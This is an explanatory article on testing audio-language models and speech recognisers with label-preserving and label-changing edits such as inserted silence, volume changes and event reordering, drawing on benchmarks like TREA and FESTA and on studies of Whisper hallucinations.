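# Audio edits that test whether sound models keep their answers: silence, volume, order and repetition

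## Sound models and the reason for altering a recording

A sound model is a computer model that takes audio as input. Examples include speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and audio-language models, which take a recording and a written question and reply in text. Researchers usually test these models by giving them recordings with known correct answers and counting how many they get right. Some researchers also edit a recording, for instance by inserting silence or making one sound louder, and compare the model's answers before and after. The model's answer should change if the edit changes the correct answer, and stay the same otherwise.

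Several groups have built sets of such edits. One set comes with TREA (temporal reasoning evaluation of audio), a benchmark that Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking and Confidence Evaluation of LALMs For Temporal Reasoning*. LALMs are large audio-language models.

### From samples to an answer

A digital recording is a long list of numbers called samples, each of which gives the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model from Alibaba's Qwen team, works with 16,000 samples a second, so ten seconds of sound are 160,000 numbers. The software first turns these into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy of the sound at each pitch and moment. According to *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), it moves a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the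 energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches by how far apart listeners judge them to be.

The spectrogram then goes into an audio encoder, a neural network that turns it into a shorter sequence of vectors. Qwen2-Audio's encoder started from the one in Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, and it puts out one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound, or 25 a second. A language model receives these vectors along with the text of the question. It writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the probability

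$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathrm{Encoder}(a))$$

where $a$ is the recording, $x_t$ the next token and $x_{<t}$ all the text so far.

No step in this chain marks which features of the sound are relevant to the question. A second of silence takes up 25 vectors, as many as a second of barking. A louder bark changes the values in the spectrogram even when the question is only whether a dog is present. Whether these differences change the answer depends on what the networks learned in training, and the practical way to find out is to edit the recording and see if the answer changes.

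Most audio-language models share this design, though the details differ. *Mizar* (2026) describes a very small model (159 million parameters) with the same parts plus a "mapper" that fits the encoder's output to the language model's input. In *Voxtral* (2025), the encoder processes long recordings in separate 30-second stretches. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the Qwen team's newer model, which has a coarser time grid of about 160 milliseconds per encoder vector. That model also receives written timestamps at random intervals in the audio.

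Two recent models do not use this chain. Gemma 4 12B has no separate audio encoder. According to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), it cuts the raw samples into 40-millisecond frames and passes each through a single linear projection, and the language model's 48 layers do the rest of the processing. Apertus 1.5 turns sound into 40 discrete codes a second, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of 4,096, so that audio enters the model in the same form as text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the software first rescales every input to a peak of -3 dBFS.

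The decibel (dB) is a logarithmic unit for ratios of sound level. Two amplitudes $A$ and $B$ differ by $20\log_{10}(A/B)$ decibels, so doubling the amplitude adds about 6 dB. dBFS measures level against the largest value a digital file can hold, so a peak of -3 dBFS is about 71% of that maximum. Turning a whole recording up or down should make almost no difference to a model like Apertus 1.5, because the rescaling undoes it, but turning up one sound among several still changes what the model receives.

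### Events, labels and altered copies

A sound event is one bounded occurrence of a sound, such as a single dog bark. *Polyphonic Sound Event and Sound Activity Detection* (2019) defines it as a specific sound produced by a distinct physical source, and notes that events range from the instantaneous (a gunshot) to the continuous (rain). Each has an onset and an offset, the times at which it starts and stops. Where one event ends and the next begins is partly a matter of convention, which has to be settled before asking a model to count events. Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues point out in *Sound Event Detection* (2021) that listeners group a run of separate steps into one event, "footsteps". Fayek and Johnson note in *Temporal Reasoning via Audio Question Answering* (2019) that two door slams in a row sound like two events, while two stretches of crowd babble in a row sound like one.

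The label is the correct answer to a particular question about a recording, so the same recording has one label for "which sound came first?" and another for "how many different sounds are there?" An altered copy is an original recording with one or more known edits applied. The flip rate is the share of altered copies on which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. If a model answers "siren" for the original and something else for 3 of its 15 altered copies, its flip rate for that recording is 20%.

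### What accuracy leaves open

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. High accuracy shows that the model has picked up something in the recordings that separates one answer from another, but it doesn't show what the model picked up.

Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, compared the situation to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary movements of the people questioning it. The system under study sorted ballroom music into seven dance styles, supposedly by rhythmic pattern, and got 190 of 206 test recordings right. Sturm then stretched or compressed each of those 190 in steps of 1%, without changing its pitch, until the system got it wrong. Changes of about 5%, or a second and a half in a 30-second recording, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Shifting the pitch by as much as 16% had little effect. The system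 labeled most of one group of cha-cha recordings "tango" after Sturm sped them up by an average of 3.7 beats a minute. Because Sturm looked for a change that would make each answer wrong, the test measured the worst case, not the typical one. Even so, a listener who knew the rhythm of a cha-cha would probably still recognize it after such a small change, and nobody could have detected the problem from the original accuracy of 92%.

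The hidden cue can also be silence. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, examined a standard dataset for telling real speech from synthetic speech. The real recordings tended to begin and end with longer pauses. When they trimmed those pauses from the test recordings only, one detector's equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where both kinds of mistake are equally common) rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. A simple network given only the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Trimming could also have removed legitimate evidence, since synthetic silence may itself sound different from real silence.

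In both cases the cue was in the training recordings and the test recordings, so relying on it would have helped just as much on more test recordings from the same source. Changing the suspected detail while keeping the rest of the recording the same exposed the cue.

### The idea from image classification

Researchers have long trained image classifiers on flipped, shifted or zoomed versions of pictures as well as the originals, a practice called data augmentation. Test-time augmentation applies the same changes after training, by having the classifier label several versions of one picture and pooling the results. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, credit this technique to Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) and put it to a new use, estimating how confident to be in a classification.

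Ordinary accuracy is an average over a whole collection of images. Bahat and Shakhnarovich wanted something narrower, the accuracy of a classifier on the particular scene in front of it, so as to decide whether to trust that one answer. There were two obstacles. They had only one picture of the scene, and at test time nobody has supplied the correct answer. They dealt with the first by making altered copies that the camera might plausibly have taken: slightly shifted, mirrored, zoomed or with different contrast. They dealt with the second by using the classifier's own choice as the point of reference. If $\hat{c}$ is the class it picks for the original and $s_{\hat{c}}(x_i)$ is the probability it gives that class on version $x_i$, the confidence score over $n$ versions, with the original among them, is

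$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{\hat{c}}(x_i).$$

This let a classifier answer 56% of 22,778 photographs of house-number digits while keeping its errors to 1%. It could answer only 17% when it used just the probability from the original picture.

The choice of edits mattered a good deal. Mirroring doesn't change what a photograph of a dog shows, but it turns a 2 into something that isn't a digit. Bahat and Shakhnarovich measured this with a score that reaches 100 when every right answer gets a higher confidence than every wrong one. When they took the confidence from a mirrored copy instead of the original, the score fell from 85.8 to 85.3 on a set of everyday photographs and from 68.1 to 38.6 on the house numbers.

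Bhattacharya and colleagues applied the idea to sound. Instead of shifts and zooms, they inserted silence, changed the volume, and changed the order, length or number of events. They also reworded the questions. Their score, the flip rate, is simpler than the image method's average of probabilities because it counts only how often the model's chosen answer differs from its first answer. The flip rate can be computed without labels, but the researchers had to be confident that each edit left the label unchanged, so they needed recordings whose contents they knew exactly.

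### How TREA was built

Bhattacharya and colleagues made each TREA recording by joining several clips end to end from ESC-50, a public collection of environmental sounds. The collection's own page, *ESC-50* by karolpiczak, lists 2,000 five-second recordings, 40 for each of 50 classes, from crying babies to chainsaws. They come from field recordings on the website Freesound.

A five-second clip of a single door knock may contain only a fraction of a second of sound, with silence or near-silence for the rest. To find how long each sound lasts, the researchers set a threshold on the signal's energy and discarded the parts that fell below it. This method is simple, but it may also discard a faint ending, such as the last of a church bell dying away.

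TREA has 600 questions, each with four answer options, divided equally among three tasks:

- **Order** (200 questions). A typical question asks which sound came after the opening of a can. No event occurs twice in the same recording, so "after the can" has one meaning.
- **Duration** (200). The question asks, for example, which sound lasted longest. The longest or shortest event differs from the others by a clear margin.
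- **Count** (200). Here events of the same class do repeat, and the example question asks how many different sound sources the recording contains.

Researchers can make exact edits to a recording when they assemble it from separate clips. They already know when each event starts and ends, so nobody has to mark the times by ear, which Mesaros and colleagues describe as slow and difficult when sounds overlap. To put two seconds of silence between a siren and a dog, they reassemble the recording with a gap. In a street recording, the same edit would interrupt the traffic noise behind both sounds, and turning up the dog would turn up the traffic too. *Sound Event Detection and Separation* (2020) gives the same reason for using artificial soundscapes: recorded ones mix several difficulties together, so researchers cannot study them one at a time.

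Joining clips end to end makes a recording less realistic. In natural surroundings, according to Mesaros and colleagues, several sounds are often active at once, and the one of interest may be far from the microphone and quieter than its surroundings. Clips placed end to end don't overlap, and they can put unrelated sounds, such as a rooster and a washing machine, next to each other. There may also be an audible seam where the background changes between clips, which could make the boundaries between events easier to find than in real life. Fayek and Johnson reduced some of these problems in an earlier and much larger set of joined recordings by overlapping neighbouring events by up to half a second and adding background noise to half of the recordings. The lack of realism seems tolerable for comparing a recording with its own altered copy, since both are artificial in the same way, but it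 matters more for predicting how a model will do on a real street.

According to karolpiczak, some of the Freesound recordings in ESC-50 had already been processed, mostly to remove certain frequencies, in ways that may differ by class. A model could in principle recognise a class by which frequencies are missing. The risk is probably smaller for models that work at 16,000 samples a second, because that rate discards everything above 8,000 hertz anyway.

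### Accuracy on the unaltered recordings

The table shows the share of correct answers on TREA before any editing. The model was told to reply with one of the four options.

| | Duration | Order | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 38.5% | 61.0% | 31.0% |
| Six people, 45 questions | 92.2% | 98.9% | 81.1% |
| Random choice | 27.5% | 23.5% | 26.5% |

The human figures come from a small sample. Each task had 15 questions, and the percentages match 83, 89 and 73 correct out of 90 answers. The gap between people and the model is far too wide for the sample size to matter, but some of the counting questions may have been hard or unclear even for people, who got 81.1% right. Qwen2-Audio answered 62 of 200 counting questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50. Guessing would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

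A low score also doesn't show which stage of the model failed. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested a second audio-language model, SALMONN, which got 34.0% of the order questions right when it answered directly. They then had SALMONN write a description of each recording and gave that description, with the question, to LLaMA-3.3-70B, a language model that received no audio. Accuracy on order rose to 69.0%. SALMONN's encoder had evidently preserved much of the information, and the model could put it into words but failed to use it when choosing an option. The same method lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on order to 51.0%, so it doesn't help every model.

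SALMONN dates from 2023 and Qwen2-Audio from 2024, and the Qwen team has since trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. The human row is still a useful reference, but the Qwen2-Audio row is a baseline from 2025 and is weak evidence of what current models can do.

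## Which edits leave the correct answer unchanged

Whether an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged depends on the question. Suppose a recording contains a can opening, then a dog barking, then a bell. Trimming the bell doesn't change which sound came after the can, but it may change which sound lasted longest.

An edit is label-preserving if the correct answer to a question about the recording stays the same, and label-changing if the correct answer becomes a different one. Some edits are neither, because they leave the question with no correct answer or with two.

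### Definitions that use an ideal model

The researchers who built TREA wrote these ideas down formally in a later paper. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, present a method for estimating when to distrust a model's answer. The name stands for functionally equivalent sampling for trust assessment. They write $X$ for the whole input, meaning the recording together with the written question. An edit $\mathcal{E}$ turns this into a new input $\tilde{X} = \mathcal{E}(X)$, which they call functionally equivalent to the original if

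$$T(\tilde{X}) = T(X) \quad \text{and} \quad M_{\text{ideal}}(\tilde{X}) = M_{\text{ideal}}(X).$$

An edit $\mathcal{C}$ gives a functionally complementary input $X' = \mathcal{C}(X)$ if

$$T(X') = T(X) \quad \text{and} \quad M_{\text{ideal}}(X') \neq M_{\text{ideal}}(X).$$

Here $T(X)$ is the task a model must do to answer correctly, such as working out the order of events. $M_{\text{ideal}}$ is an imaginary model that always behaves as it should, so $M_{\text{ideal}}(X)$ is the correct answer. The condition on $T$ rules out swapping in an unrelated question that happens to have the same answer. For example, if the dog came after the can and also made the second-longest sound, "dog" answers both a question about order and a question about length, but the two questions are different tasks.

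When only the recording changes, the condition on $T$ holds automatically, so "functionally equivalent" means label-preserving and "functionally complementary" means label-changing. The FESTA definitions also cover edits to the question. For example, a paraphrase is equivalent, while replacing "in front of" with "behind" in a question about a picture is complementary.

The definitions don't settle doubtful cases. The ideal model doesn't exist, so a tester has to work out the correct answer without it, usually from a list of the sounds in the recording and when they occur. There is no formula for $T$ either, and testers have to judge whether two questions pose the same task.

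Label-preserving edits can therefore be combined. If adding silence keeps the answer, and then turning up the bell keeps it too, the two edits together keep it. But each edit has to be safe for the recording as already edited. Turning the dog down a little may be harmless several times, until one more reduction makes the bark inaudible. *DeepCruiser* (2018), which describes an early tool for testing speech recognisers, limits how edits to volume, speed and clarity can accumulate, so that people hear the original and the altered copy as the same. Two label-changing edits may not change the answer when combined, since swapping the dog and the bell changes what follows the can, and swapping them again changes it back.

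### The edits in TREA and FESTA

For TREA, Bhattacharya and colleagues inserted silence and changed the volume for every type of question, but used each of their other three edits for only one type. FESTA adds, for each type, an edit that changes the correct answer.

| Type of question | Label-preserving edits (TREA) | Label-changing edit (FESTA) |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Insert silence; change volume; change how long events last | Swap the positions of events |
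| Duration | Insert silence; change volume; shuffle the events | Replace the longest or shortest event with a sound not already in the recording |
| Count | Insert silence; change volume; change the number of repetitions | Add new sound events |

Moving events around appears in two rows of the table, with opposite effects. It leaves the answer unchanged when the question is which sound lasted longest, but changes it when the question is which sound came next. Bhattacharya and colleagues make the same point about trimming, since shortening an event preserves the answer to a question about order but can change the answer to one about duration.

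Even adding silence or changing the volume leaves the correct answer unchanged only because of the kinds of questions in TREA. Inserting silence would change the answer to "how long after the can did the dog bark?", and making the bark louder could change the answer to "which sound was loudest?" The size of the edit also matters, and FESTA uses short silences and minor volume adjustments.

### One recording and three questions

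An example seven-second recording has a can opening for 1 second, a dog barking for 2 seconds and a bell ringing for 4 seconds, in that order. The table gives the correct answers to three questions about the recording after different edits, each applied to the original. Changed answers are in bold.

| Edit | Which sound came directly after the can? | Which sound lasted longest? | How many different sources are there? |
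|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dog | Bell | 3 |
| Insert 2 s of silence after the can | Dog | Bell | 3 |
| Make the dog 6 dB louder | Dog | Bell | 3 |
| Swap the dog and the bell | **Bell** | Bell | 3 |
| Trim the bell to 1 s | Dog | **Dog** | 3 |
| Add another 2 s bark after the first | Dog | Bell, or a tie | 3 |
| Add a 1 s siren at the end | Dog | Bell | **4** |
| Replace the bell with 5 s of rain | Dog | **Rain** | 3 |

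The extra bark leaves the number of sources at three, so the answer to the counting question doesn't change. But "which sound lasted longest?" becomes ambiguous. If it means the longest single event, the answer is still the bell, at 4 seconds against 2 for each bark. If it means the total time for each kind of sound, the dog ties with the bell at 4 seconds.

The correct count also depends on what "source" means. If the added bark comes from a different recording, a listener may well hear two dogs and count four sources instead of three. The count stays at three only if "source" means a kind of sound, or if the editor copies the original bark.

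Random shuffling is a poor choice for order questions, whether the tester wants the answer to change or stay the same. Suppose a clip contains a can, a dog and a bell, in that order, and the question asks which sound comes directly after the can. Of the five other possible orders, one (bell, can, dog) keeps the dog as the answer, two change it to the bell, and two put the can last, which leaves the question without an answer. A tester who wants the answer to change therefore has to choose which events to swap.

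A more reliable approach is to recompute the answer after every edit, as *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does. This benchmark consists of artificial ten-second scenes with yes-or-no questions, and its software computes each answer from a timeline of every event in the scene. Of the 3,000 altered scenes, 2,302 have edits that preserve the answer and 698 have edits to the evidence, which may change it. Changes to the number of repetitions are among the 698, although TREA treats them as preserving the answer. The two benchmarks are consistent because TRACE has questions about how many times a sound occurs, whereas TREA's example question is about how many different sources there are.

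Changing the number of repetitions does not always change the correct answer. If the question is whether the dog barks more than once, going from two barks to three leaves the answer at "yes". Recomputing the answer after the edit gives the right label in such cases, whereas assuming that every change in repetitions changes the label would not.

The same kind of edit can also keep or change the correct answer to a single question, depending on which sound is inserted. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Changes*, made 600 artificial soundscapes and asked models which of two named sounds was present. They then replaced that sound with either a different recording of the same class, which keeps the answer, or a recording of the other named class, which changes it. Both replacements filled the same stretch of the soundscape, and the team matched the level and blended the edges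 in the same way for each.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio-language model, changed its answer in 73.2% of trials when Wang and colleagues replaced a sound with one from a different class, and in 12.3% when the replacement came from the same class, which left the correct answer unchanged. As a control, they cut out the original sound and put it back, and the model changed its answer in only 0.6% of trials. Cutting and pasting therefore explains very little of the 12.3%, and most of it must come from using a different example of the same kind of sound.

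### Testing without knowing the correct answer

The correct answers to TREA's questions are known, but often nobody knows the correct answers for other audio, such as a large archive of speech without transcripts. Software testers had the same problem long before audio-language models existed. They call a way to decide whether an output is correct an oracle, and many programs have no practical oracle.

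Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed testing a program by checking a known relation between its outputs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns 34 one way and a different number the other way, the tester knows that at least one result is wrong, even without knowing the true distance.

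Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form of such a relation:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n)).$$

Here $f$ is the program under test and $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are its inputs. If the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds between the inputs, the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$ should hold between the outputs. For a sound model, let $x_1$ be a recording with a question and $x_2$ the same question with an edited copy of the recording. The model passes if $f(x_2) = f(x_1)$ when the edit is label-preserving, or if $f(x_2) \neq f(x_1)$ when it is label-changing. A model that fails either test has given at least one wrong answer. The flip rate on label-preserving copies is the share of those copies on which the model's answer changes.

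Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model that answers "bell" for the original and for every label-preserving copy passes even if the correct answer is "dog". Cho and colleagues measured how common this is in text tasks by running about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, including an older version of GPT-4, using datasets with known answers. In about 27% of tests, the outputs satisfied the relation although the answer to the original was wrong. In about 11%, the outputs broke the relation although the answer to the original was right, which usually indicates a mistake on the altered input that checking only the original answer would miss.

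Testing a model by editing its input can also raise false alarms. In arithmetic, $x$ and $-x$ always have the same square, so a program that squares numbers is faulty if it gives different results for the two. Edits to language are less exact. When Cho and colleagues examined 967 failures by hand, only 62% were genuine faults in the models. The most common cause of false alarms was the edit itself. In one case, random misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, so a different answer was not good evidence of a fault in the model.

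In text, as in sound, whether an edit changes the correct answer depends on the question. Changing "tallest building" to "highest building" doesn't change the answer to a factual question, but changing "the movie was great" to "the movie was superb" may change the answer when the task is to score how positive a review is.

### False alarms in ASTER

*CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021) reports that most automated tests of speech recognisers are metamorphic and usually assume that a subtle disturbance to the audio should leave the transcript unchanged. *ASTER* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to much less subtle edits to test how well recognisers transcribe people who stutter. Existing recordings of stuttered speech were not varied enough and lacked a reliable record of the intended words, so Liu, Li and colleagues altered fluent recordings to resemble stuttering.

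ASTER, their testing tool, first locates the words and syllables in a recording, then applies one or more of five edits:

- **Block:** insert 50 to 200 milliseconds of silence between two syllables of a word.
- **Prolongation:** stretch a syllable to between two and four times its length.
- **Sound repetition:** copy a syllable two to four times.
- **Word repetition:** copy a whole word.
- **Interjection:** add filler sounds such as "uh", taken from the same recording so that the voice matches.

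The recogniser should produce the same text for the altered recording as for the original. Liu and colleagues began with 1,212 recordings that five recognition models had all transcribed identically, so the starting material was fairly easy. ASTER uses the language model BERT to turn each text into a vector, then measures the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It flags a suspected failure if the similarity between the recogniser's output and the original text is below 0.8.

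About 31.43% of the flagged failures were false positives, so counting every flag would have overstated the number of real failures by nearly half. The researchers don't trust the flags directly, mainly because some altered recordings are so malformed that even people can't make out the words. Failing to transcribe such a recording isn't a real failure. The tool favours copies on which several recognisers disagree, since a copy that at least one of them can transcribe is probably intelligible, but this evidently doesn't filter out all the bad audio.

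Repeating a word changes the correct answer for some transcription tasks but not others, just as shuffling changes the answer to questions about order but not duration. If a speaker says "the the weather", a word-for-word transcript should contain "the" twice. ASTER's relation requires it once, because the aim is to recover the sentence the speaker intended. That aim is sensible for a voice assistant but probably wrong for a clinician who wants a record of the stutter. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors of three commercial recognisers into types, and 14.29% were repeated words, as in "HeHeHe plays for Pisa". Where the edit had repeated the word, some of these would be roughly right under a word-for-word standard.

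### What listeners can check

Liu and colleagues had three people listen to the suspected failures and compare what they heard with the transcript. Listening catches problems that a timeline doesn't show. For example, a timeline may list a bark from second 3 to second 5 that a listener can't hear because it is too quiet or the edit has distorted it.

It helps to ask listeners separately whether they can still make out what is in an edited recording, which they can't if a sentence is garbled, and whether they would give the same answer as before. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes a study in which people judged whether each artificial input was valid, and then whether the valid ones still had their original label. An edit can change the answer even when the recording is perfectly clear, for example by making the bell sound shorter than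 the dog sound when the question is about duration.

To test realism, Liu and colleagues played people pairs of clips, one of real stuttering and one made by ASTER, and asked which was real. Across 100 completed surveys, they found no significant difference in how accurately people identified the real and the artificial clips. This is some evidence that the edits resemble stuttering, but it doesn't show that the words stayed intelligible, since real stuttered speech can also be hard to follow.

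Listeners are useful even when the correct answer is known from how the recording was made. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests whether audio-language models use vocal cues beyond the words, such as emotion. The researchers based the labels on how they constructed the examples, and five people per task checked whether the difference was audible. On one task, their accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%. The researchers suspect that the listeners' differing backgrounds explain the spread, though it is hard to be sure with only five people. If careful listeners often miss a difference, a model's failure to respond to it is weaker evidence about the model.

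The human scores for TREA come from unaltered recordings, so they don't show whether the altered copies were equally clear. In *FESTA*, Bhattacharya and colleagues describe making the altered copies as a semi-automated process with limited human supervision. This process is probably adequate for short silences and small volume changes in recordings assembled from known clips. Having a few people answer the same questions about the altered copies would show whether the edits made the task harder for people as well. This check seems most worthwhile for counting questions, because people found those hardest even before any editing.

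Human checking is slow, but other methods can partly replace it. Asyrofi and colleagues generate speech from written sentences and give it to several recognisers. If the recogniser under test gets a sentence wrong and another gets it right, they count it as a failure. If all of them get it wrong, they set the recording aside as indeterminable, because the generated speech may be at fault. This takes no listening time, but it discards clear recordings that every recogniser gets wrong, which a listener would have counted as real failures.

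## Inserting silence

Inserting silence is the mildest edit in TREA because it only lengthens the gaps between sounds. Bhattacharya and colleagues choose random positions between sounds and insert a silence of random length at each one.

### Making the gap

In the seven-second example of a can (1 second), a dog (2 seconds) and a bell (4 seconds), putting two seconds of silence between the dog and the bell takes four steps:

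1. Find the boundary between the two events. It lies 3 seconds in, after sample 48,000 if the recording has 16,000 samples a second.
2. Choose a duration. Two seconds is 32,000 samples.
3. Create 32,000 samples of silence.
4. Join the first part of the recording, the silence and the rest.

If the original has samples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the boundary comes after sample $k$ and the gap is $m$ samples long, the altered copy is

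$$(x_1, \ldots, x_k, \underbrace{0, \ldots, 0}_{m}, x_{k+1}, \ldots, x_n).$$

The zeros here are digital silence, which no microphone records, because even a quiet room has some hum and the recording equipment adds a little noise. If the original has a faint hiss behind the sounds, a run of zeros makes the hiss stop and start again, so the copy contains a change in background noise as well as a pause. Room tone, a recording of a room where nothing is happening, avoids this if it matches the background on both sides of the pause. In TREA it often can't match both, because the neighbouring clips come from different places.

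Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, compared the two kinds of filler on 6,267 short spoken phrases. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed each phrase without filler, with two seconds of zeros on each side, and with two seconds of room tone on each side. Zolkepli included the zeros as a control that should make no difference, because Whisper already pads every short recording to 30 seconds. Adding room tone lowered the share of phrases recovered from 69.8% to 68.5% for Whisper large-v3, and from 41.1% to 35.4% for a version that other developers had retrained on Malay speech. The choice of filler can therefore matter much more for one model than for another. The argument about padding applies only to silence around a recording, since a gap in the middle moves everything after it to a later time.

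Inserting silence can also add clicks at the joins, because a sound wave is rarely at exactly zero where it is cut. If the last sample before the gap is 0.2 and the next is 0, the jump produces a click. In the spectrogram, a click is a brief burst of energy across all the frequency bands, and a model could mistake it for a tap or a knock, which would matter most in a counting question. Editors usually prevent clicks by fading the sound out and in over a few milliseconds (a 5-millisecond fade is 80 samples). The risk is probably low in TREA, because Bhattacharya and colleagues had already trimmed each clip to the part above an energy threshold, so most cuts fall where the sound is faint. A tester can check for this problem by cutting a recording and rejoining it with no gap, much like the control in *Beyond Answer Changes*.

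Inserting the pause also lengthens the recording from seven seconds to nine, adds 50 vectors to the output of Qwen2-Audio's encoder, and moves the start of the bell from second 3 to second 5. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the pause, the later position of the bell or the extra length. Adding the two seconds of silence at the end instead helps separate these causes, because it lengthens the recording without delaying any event, though each event's position still changes if a model represents it as a fraction of the total length.

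Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AudioICL-Bench*, tested whether audio-language models can distinguish a recording's total length from the time during which it contains sound. In an easier task, five models received five worked examples and then had to give the length of a white noise lasting 1 to 20 seconds. In a harder task, random silences interrupted the sound, and the models had to give its total length without the gaps. Only the exact number of seconds counted as right. The models scored between 3.3% and 8.0% on the unbroken noise and between 4.0% and 14.0% on the broken sound, where guessing gives 5%. The gaps did not lower the scores overall, but scores on the unbroken noise were already so close to chance that they had little room to fall.

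It is unclear how often inserted silence alone changes a model's answers on TREA. Bhattacharya and colleagues report how often answers changed for each type of question, but they pool silence with the other edits and with reworded questions.

### A gap inside a sound

Inserting silence inside an event is more likely to change an answer than inserting it between events. For example, putting two seconds of silence in the middle of the four-second bell leaves two stretches of ringing, each two seconds long. The table compares this edit with inserting silence between the dog and the bell, with changed answers in bold.

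| Question | Original | Gap between dog and bell | Gap in the middle of the bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times does a bell sound? | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Which single event lasted longest? | Bell | Bell | **No single answer** |
| Which kind of sound lasted longest in total? | Bell | Bell | Bell |
| How many different kinds of sound are there? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| At what second does the bell first start? | 3 | **5** | 3 |

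The question about the longest single event no longer has a single correct answer, because the bark and both stretches of ringing now last 2 seconds each. If the dog had barked for 3 seconds, the correct answer would have changed from "bell" to "dog". Under the definition in Bhattacharya and colleagues' *FESTA*, inserting silence into the ringing is therefore not a functionally equivalent edit for this question, though it is for the question about kinds of sound.

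Whether the split bell counts as two events depends partly on the length of the gap. In ASTER, a tool that imitates stuttering, the recogniser's correct output is still one word after a gap of up to 200 milliseconds. A bell with a 50-millisecond gap would probably also be heard as one bell. A two-second gap is long enough for most listeners to hear two stretches of sound, but the second would begin without the strike that normally starts a bell's ring, so some people may hear one bell and a faulty recording. The easiest way to get a clear count is to insert silence only at boundaries, as TREA does.

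### Text that nobody said

Speech recognition offers a cleaner test, because adding silence before or after a sentence should never add words to the transcript, though it often does. Text that a speech recogniser outputs although nobody said it is called a hallucinated transcript, and Whisper produces many of them. This is still a practical problem because large-v3, the version used in most of these experiments, is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, according to Zolkepli.

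In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) began with 80 speech recordings, averaging about 10 seconds, that Whisper large-v3 transcribed correctly. (ASR is automatic speech recognition.) They added 1, 10, 20 or 30 seconds of silence before the speech, after it or on both sides, making 12 versions of each recording and 960 in all. They detected hallucinations in 17.1% of these versions. Silence was nearly as disruptive as added sounds such as animal noises and machinery, for which the figure was 21.1%.

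Their detector checked for passages repeated back to back and for phrases on a list of Whisper's common hallucinations. Listed phrases appeared in 67.5% of the hallucinations with added silence, compared with 21.6% of those with other added sounds. Repetition was more common with other sounds, appearing in 80.3% of hallucinations, compared with 34.1% for silence.

The 17.1% is probably too low. Barański and colleagues left common English phrases off the list to avoid deleting real speech. One was "thank you", which made up about a quarter of the text Whisper produced for recordings without speech. If Whisper transcribed a sentence correctly and then added "thank you" over the silence, the detector would have missed it. False alarms seem rare, because the detector found nothing in the transcripts of the 80 original recordings.

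Many of the listed phrases look like the ends of online videos. "Thanks for watching" was the second most common, and another credits subtitles to the Amara.org community. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) write in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that nobody checked this material by hand, and that stretches of silence, noise or music may have come with unrelated text. Whisper's decoder, the half of the network that writes the transcript, works much like a language model. Zolkepli argues that when the sound provides little evidence, the decoder falls back on text that was common in training. To output nothing, the decoder has to stop immediately, and it saw few examples of that in training.

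### The 30-second window

Whisper processes audio in windows of 30 seconds, and Barański and colleagues found noticeably more hallucinations in recordings longer than that. They break the figures down by length only for added sounds that are not speech, but the pattern is steep:

| Length of each added sound | Recordings with a detected hallucination |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3% |
| 10 s | 11.9% |
| 20 s | 27.8% |
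| 30 s | 44.5% |

Ten seconds of speech and 20 seconds of added silence fill Whisper's 30-second window. If 30 seconds of silence follow the speech, the last 10 fall into a second window, which contains no speech. Whisper also applies extra rules when it moves from one window to the next, and Barański and colleagues suspect that these rules cause part of the increase.

The boundary can't explain everything, though, because Whisper also hallucinated on recordings without speech that fit into one window. It did so on 11.6% of 10-second recordings, 27.4% of 20-second recordings and 62.3% of 30-second recordings. The rate was also high for 1-second recordings, at 52.1%. Cutting the same sound to a different length often changed the text Whisper produced, so length itself seems to matter.

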